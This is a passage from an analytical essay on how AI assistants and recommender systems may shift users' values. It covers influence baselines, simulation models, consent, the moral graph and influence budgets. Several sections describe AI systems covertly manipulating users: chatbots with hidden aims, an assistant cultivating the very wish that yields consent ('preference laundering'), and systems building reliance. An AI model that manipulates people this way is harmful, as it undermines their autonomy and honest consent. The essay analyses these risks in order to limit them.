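A recommendation system can't do nothing, because something has to appear at the top of the page. Researchers have compared social media feeds with chronological posts, random posts, other recommendation systems and no platform at all. The choice of baseline affects what counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. This measures the influence of the whole platform. A company that compared a new ranking method only with its old one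 could find no difference and truthfully report that the new method had no influence, even if both feeds influenced people compared with having no platform.

The same problem arose with the army squads, since no way of assigning the rooms was neutral. If Joan's assistant refused to discuss meat with her, she might ask a friend, a different chatbot or nobody, and the baseline would be different in each case.

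Even if designers agreed on what inaction means, they would still have to predict what Joan would have come to value. The panel studies are little help here, because they found so little lasting change that, for most people and most values, the best forecast for the next few years is roughly no change. A learner that used this forecast as Joan's natural course would in effect be serving her initial self, with the same risk of lock-in. It would serve most people well but fail the few whose values were about to change a lot, such as people about to emigrate.

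Joan's past behavior doesn't reliably show her natural course either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so repeated requests don't prove that Joan has a preference of her own. This feedback doesn't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken it. Asking her directly has problems too. Kanwal and Tran note that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People also tend to like something more after choosing it, and this effect is strongest when the preference was weak to begin with, as Joan's concern for animals is.

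A randomized comparison would avoid some of these problems. A company could give the assistant to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves' values a year later. Suppose noise alone makes people change 18% of their answers between two surveys, as in the earlier example about caged hens, and the assistant raises this to 20%. The company would need about 6,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on one question. The result would also be an average, so it might show that the assistant had changed about 2% of users, but not whether Joan was one of them.

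### When society's norms are changing too

Even a large experiment assumes that the people without an assistant show what life would be like if nobody had one. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give a reason to doubt this. Their model follows three things: a user's values V, the assistant's record of those values M, and the values E that would serve her best in the society around her. In the simplest version,

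change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from society at speed w, and the assistant updates its record of her values at speed λ. This record averages over her past values, so it lags behind her current ones, and the assistant pulls her back toward it with strength α.

If society's norms drift at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing them by

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

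Without the assistant's pull, α is zero and the lag is v / w. The lag doubles if the assistant pulls as strongly as it updates, and is six times as long if it pulls five times as strongly. Any constant pull lengthens the lag, but the increase is smaller when the record updates faster.

The user may not notice, because in the model she trusts the assistant as long as its record resembles her present values. Her values and the record can therefore fall out of date together while she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In a simulation of a sudden shift in norms, users with weak assistants soon adapted, while users with strong ones stayed far behind and kept relying on them. The simple equations imply slow recovery rather than a permanent trap. At the model's default speeds, after the initial jolt, the gap halves about every 32 steps when α is 0.1 and about every 89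 steps when α is 0.5.

These results follow almost directly from the assumption that assistants pull people toward their past values. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they reason that people will trust an assistant more, and so absorb more from it, if it closely reflects their values. That is plausible, but their evidence is a simulation. The chatbot experiments described earlier mostly moved people away from their initial views, and none tested an assistant that had learned about its user over years.

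The most interesting result concerns the baseline. Norms depend partly on what people already value, so Tomašev and colleagues also let E move toward the population's average values at a speed κ. The norms then drift at

speed = outside speed / (1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ))

where the outside speed is how fast technology and other conditions would move the norms by themselves. If κ equals w, the norms move at half the outside speed without the assistants' pull, and at a third of it when α equals λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because the assistants slow down people and norms together. Somebody who had never used an assistant would be learning from slower-moving norms too. A study that compared her with users would underestimate what the assistants had done, because they had also changed her.

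Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that weakens its pull when its user falls behind and updates its record of her faster. In their simulations, this lets users catch up after a sudden shift. But the assistant can do this only if it has access to E, and the model defines E as the right direction. They acknowledge that the model can't distinguish a healthy shift in norms from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a strong pull toward the past might protect people during a harmful shift. If Joan's neighbors turned against a minority, the proposed assistant would treat her reluctance to join in as a lag and weaken its pull toward the values she used to hold.

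## Can a learner find out which changes a person would accept?

The assistant could ask Joan whether she wants to keep up with her neighbors before it treats her reluctance as a lag. If her views had already changed, it could try to work out why. Its designers could also limit how far it may change her views, so that its mistakes do less harm. Much of the work on these methods concerns recommender systems, but the same difficulties arise with moral values.

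### What clicks leave out

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified version of the formula a social media platform might use to rank posts. Leaving out a few terms, it is

score = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) − 10 × P(clickbait)

where P(share) is the probability that the user will share the post. Nothing in the formula represents whether she wants to be someone who shares such posts. If Joan keeps sharing angry posts about farmers and wishes she didn't, the platform will show her more of them. Brown argues that people need recommender systems that they can control and that explain their recommendations.

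Asking people provides information that their behavior doesn't, at least about films. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied members of the film site MovieLens, who guessed how they would rate particular films. A single guess predicted the later rating better than all the system's signals combined, and adding it to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. But members ignored most of the requests for a guess, and the most confident were somewhat too optimistic.

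Summaries of a member's earlier guesses could not replace a guess about the film in question. An assistant would probably learn more by asking Joan about a particular slaughterhouse visit than about "influence" in general. Her answers would probably still be less accurate than guesses about films, because people find it harder to predict how an experience will change what they care about.

### Asking before recommending

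*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that a system can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones just by working out which changes it caused. If a system's recommendations give two people a taste for horror films, one may be pleased and the other upset.

Ashton and Franklin criticize a method from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It uses records of past behavior to predict how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, then penalizes shifts outside a range that the designers consider safe. As Ashton and Franklin describe it, the method treats as natural the shift people would undergo if they saw random recommendations. But Joan may want a change that random recommendations would never produce.

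Disapproving of a taste is also different from wanting to lose it. Someone can have a guilty pleasure, wish in a general way that she didn't enjoy it, and have no plans to stop. A learner therefore has to find out what she would like to become, as well as what she thinks of her current tastes.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask for her consent first. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's contents. The system could also show people what it has inferred about them. If someone had watched several 1970s musicals and the system wrongly inferred that she loved them, she could correct it.

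This would be harder than classifying films, because a classification board has watched the film, whereas a chatbot's designers can't know what a conversation will do to Joan. The experiments on chatbots measured average effects, so designers asking honestly for her consent might say, "Conversations like this make people slightly more ambitious on average, but we can't predict the effect on you." That is still worth telling her, although it is much less informative than a description of how she would change.

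### Combining the answers

Even good answers can contradict one another. Stuart Armstrong, who helped show that behavior alone can't reveal what a person wants, has proposed a procedure for combining someone's preferences and meta-preferences into a single reward function. It starts with small comparisons that people make in their heads, such as between being rich and being poor with everything else the same. Because questions can create new preferences, the system asks only brief hypothetical questions that don't take people far from their ordinary frame of mind. It weights each preference by how strongly the person holds it, and meta-preferences raise or lower those weights.

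Suppose Joan's taste for lamb counts 5 in favor of lamb and her concern for animals counts 3 in favor of lentils, so lamb wins. If her wish to care more about animals raises that 3 by half, to 4.5, lamb still wins. If the wish is strong enough to double it, to 6, lentils win. This method rightly lets a serious wish change the result where a passing one would not.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Applying it to Joan would be much harder, because somebody would have to measure the weights. The result would also describe her at only one point in time, and Armstrong acknowledges that leaving room for moral growth is difficult.

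Armstrong also expects people to reject a machine's summary of their values simply because a machine produced it. One remedy would be to involve them in writing it. Armstrong has suggested that, if the summary seemed safe enough, a system might subtly manipulate people toward accepting it. In Joan's case, such manipulation would violate one of the preferences the summary was supposed to include.

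### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people to judge changes of values directly. They use "value" in a narrower sense than usual, for what a person attends to when making a choice because attending to it is part of living well. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for a place where they can talk intimately, which reflects a value. She may also check that the restaurant is open, but only as a means to an end.

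The study recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. The others were about a boy who refuses to do his homework and the weapons rioters used on January 6. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about choices they had made and what they had focused on. It summarized their answers on a "values card", which they could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

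GPT-4 also wrote stories in which an invented person moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these stories and judged whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what was important about the old one or balanced it with something else that mattered. When a majority thought the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. For example, participants thought it wiser for a chatbot to help people put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints.

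The researchers call the resulting network a moral graph. They ranked the values in it with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. If people judge value B wiser than value A, and value C wiser than B, PageRank counts both judgments in favor of C.

The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value. Participants then saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said theirs had ended up in a fair place. The researchers also looked at a value they call "informed autonomy", which came up most often among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose toward the top of the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had set the system to give those participants extra weight.

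People with different politics agreed on a lot, which is encouraging. But the low number of cycles is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because a graph with barely more arrows than values has few places where a cycle could form. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally good stories about the reverse changes. If people approved of those too, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's skill at writing persuasive stories.

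A bigger problem for a learner that wants to know whether Joan's change was legitimate is that an arrow doesn't record how a real person got from one value to the other. In Ammann's example, Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz, so they would follow the same arrow, although only Elsa joined a cult. The judgments also come from other people, who tend to see changes they like as authentic. A better use of the method might be to show Joan stories about different ways of coming to care more about animals and ask which she would accept for herself.

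### Inferring why someone changed

Often nobody will have asked the person in advance, so the learner will have to infer the cause of a change after it has happened. Records of choices don't help much. *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure. But the cause determines what the learner should do. Keswani and colleagues, who ran the kidney study, suggest reweighting a person's answers when a change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise when the answers are merely unstable.

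Suppose Joan tells her assistant for the first time that factory farming should be illegal. She may have misread the question, be repeating what her hiking club thinks, or have found good reasons. A month later, someone asks her again in private. The table shows how the learner would use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of these three explanations if she gave the same answer. All the starting numbers are invented.

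| Explanation | Probability before | Chance she repeats the view | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Pressure | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Reasons | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

The products add up to 0.41, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. One private retest has roughly doubled the probability that Joan changed her mind for good reasons. If she had gone back to her old view, that probability would have fallen to about 0.10.

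This works only because the table leaves out covert persuasion. Suppose a chatbot with a hidden aim may have talked Joan into her new view, and that views acquired this way are as likely to last as views based on reasons (0.8). If the learner divides the original 0.3 for reasons equally between reasons and covert persuasion, each ends up at about 0.29 after the retest. A second private retest with the same chances would raise both to about 0.41. The learner becomes more confident that the change is real but learns nothing about which of the two caused it, because each retest multiplies both probabilities by the same number. If views acquired through covert persuasion were slightly more likely to last than views based on good reasons, each retest that found the new view intact would be slight evidence for manipulation over good reasons.

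More retests can't solve this problem, because they only show whether a change lasted, and manipulation depends on how somebody caused the change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, a definition that doesn't depend on how long the result lasts.

A record of what Joan saw would help much more. Suppose the learner searches for a log of a conversation with a chatbot that had a hidden aim. It would find one 90% of the time if covert persuasion had caused the change, and 10% of the time otherwise. After one retest, finding such a log would raise the probability of covert persuasion from 0.29 to 0.79 and lower the probability that reasons caused the change to 0.09. Finding none would lower the probability of covert persuasion to about 0.04, provided that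 the records were complete enough that such a log would probably have been in them.

The learner could also ask Joan for her reasons, but people readily invent reasons for views they never held. The learner would find out more by seeing how she responds when a reason fails. If she says that a film convinced her, the learner can tell her that the film was doctored and see whether she becomes less sure. If she doesn't, she may have other reasons, which she could explain, or her view may no longer depend on reasons at all.

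The table also forces the learner to choose between pressure and reasons, although a change can start with one and end with the other.

### Limiting the system's own influence

If a learner can't reliably tell what caused a change, its designers can at least restrict the changes it causes itself. Kanwal and Tran propose two limits. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The gap between the two courses is

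Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where E is the expected, or average, result and d measures the distance between the two averages. The system must then satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

so B is a budget for the whole period and δ_max is a cap on the gap at any one time.

Suppose Joan's concern for animals would have stayed at 3 on a ten-point scale without the assistant. With it, her concern is 3.5 in the first month and 4 in each of the next three. The monthly gaps are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which total 3.5. These gaps are acceptable if B is 4 and δ_max is 1.

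But if her concern stays at 4 for a fifth month, the total rises to 4.5 and exceeds the budget, even though the assistant hasn't moved her any further. To stay within the budget, the assistant would have to move her back toward 3, which would interfere with her values again. A budget that counted only new movement would avoid this.

Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it controls only the size of the gap. The assistant could move Joan a full point in the first month and still comply. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows each month.

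Using averages creates another loophole. A system with an even chance of raising Joan's concern by 2 or lowering it by 2 would leave the average at 3, so the measured gap would be zero. Such a system is plausible, since researchers have used the same chatbot to push some people toward utilitarianism and others toward deontology. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes, instead of the averages, would close the loophole.

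These faults are fixable. Deciding who should set the limits is harder. Kanwal and Tran call the limits "meta-preferences", but designers would choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the thresholds. If Joan had hired the assistant to help her care more about animals, a tight budget would restrict the change she had asked for. She could reasonably allow a large budget for changes in her views on animals and almost none for changes in her party politics.

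A limit that is safe on the first day may also fail later. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a system that can only give advice. Let ε be the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

new ε = (1 − f) × ε + g × (1 − ε)

where g is how much the message builds reliance and f is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.1 for g and 0.02 for f, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one message and about 65% of the time after twelve. A safety test that measured her reliance after the first message would badly underestimate the system's influence.

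Checking each message for harmful advice wouldn't be enough either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Oberman proves that a cap on ε, imposed from outside, limits how much control the person can lose, and that resetting the system's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. A small change in the interval between resets can matter. In one example, the system never tries to build reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. Oberman models only how far people follow advice and leaves changes in what they want to future work, so these results don't show that the same safeguards would protect Joan's values.

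### When meta-preferences conflict or change

Joan wants to be open to good arguments, and she also wants to go on caring about animals. A persuasive defense of eating meat would put those wishes in conflict. Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting how much conflict a system may create among a person's immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. But Joan already has such a conflict, and she could resolve it either by caring more about animals or by giving up the wish to care more. The learner can't find out which she would prefer from a rule that only measures the amount of conflict. The rule would also discourage the system from pointing out a conflict she would want to know about.

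Still, conflicting meta-preferences can be useful. A learner can treat an objection to a process as a limit and a wish about a result as an aim. Joan's two original wishes are then compatible, because the system may help her care more about animals but may not trick her into it. When two wishes about results conflict, the learner can ask her which matters more in that case. If she doesn't know, it seems right to follow another of Kanwal and Tran's rules, that the system should protect people's future options when it is unsure what they want.

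Meta-preferences also change. Ashton and Franklin consider them more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. Their claim is plausible, but researchers have mostly surveyed people only once about their wishes for moral change, so those surveys don't test it.

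In practice, the system should date each permission and ask again from time to time. If Joan withdraws a permission, the system should stop at once, since stopping usually does her little harm. If she grants permission for stronger influence, it could wait a week and check that she still means it. The delay would protect her from a passing mood and from the kind of short-lived shift that chatbots caused in people's priorities, but not from influence that lasts longer than a week.

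### When the system changes the meta-preferences

Asking people's permission doesn't help if the system can change their answer. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their consent. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become part of what its users want.

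Suppose a company that sells plant-based food makes Joan's assistant. Every week it asks how compassionate she would like to be, and responds warmly when she says "more". By spring she asks it to help her give up meat. She has consented before any change in her diet, and the assistant has never lied to her, but it has spent months producing the wish that led her to consent.

A ban on all influence over meta-preferences would go too far. Brown describes an unhappy lawyer who might realize that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. The question helped create the wish, but hardly anyone would call the colleague manipulative. The food company's assistant differs from the colleague because it keeps asking, rewards one answer and profits from it.

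Designers can reduce the danger by having someone else record Joan's meta-preferences before she starts using the system. They can also remove the system's incentive to change those meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin cite earlier work showing that a recommender has no incentive to manipulate people's preferences if it serves the preferences they would have had without the recommender. Designers could similarly give the system no credit for permissions it talked Joan into giving. This needs a baseline, with the usual difficulties, and relying too long on her early answers would produce lock-in.

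These safeguards don't rest on Joan's meta-preferences at all, because a rule against manipulating people into giving permission can't depend on their permission. Medicine has a similar rule. Patients decide which operations to have, but a doctor may not pressure them into agreeing, even if they later say they didn't mind the pressure.

### The records a learner would need

To judge a change in Joan, a learner would need information that most systems don't collect.

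| Record | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Her reasons, recorded at the time | Whether her view depends on anything that could turn out to be false | People can invent reasons |
| What she saw and who chose it | Whether somebody hid facts or aims from her | It misses what happened elsewhere |
| Private answers weeks later | Whether the change was noise or compliance | Covert persuasion can last too |
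| Permission she gave beforehand | Whether she wanted this kind of influence | The system may have prompted it |

The learner should record Joan's reasons before it offers its own, because *Full-Stack Alignment* notes that after a long conversation it is hard to separate what people would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The record of what she saw should include the system's instructions, since a transcript alone might not reveal that a chatbot had a hidden aim. Somebody other than the assistant should conduct the retest, using new cases so that she can't repeat a remembered verdict. The permission should name the method, the purpose and the likely size of the effect.

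Nobody would put up with this for every opinion, and most of the MovieLens members wouldn't even answer one question about a film. It would make more sense to collect these records only when a system is about to act on a change in an important way, such as by replanning Joan's career or drafting a letter that breaks off contact with her family.

The records would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate Joan, because they show which reasons persuade her, which influences have a lasting effect on her and what she will agree to. If the company that runs the assistant holds them, she has to trust it not to use them that way. An independent auditor could hold them instead, and tell the assistant only whether to follow a change, wait or ask Joan again.
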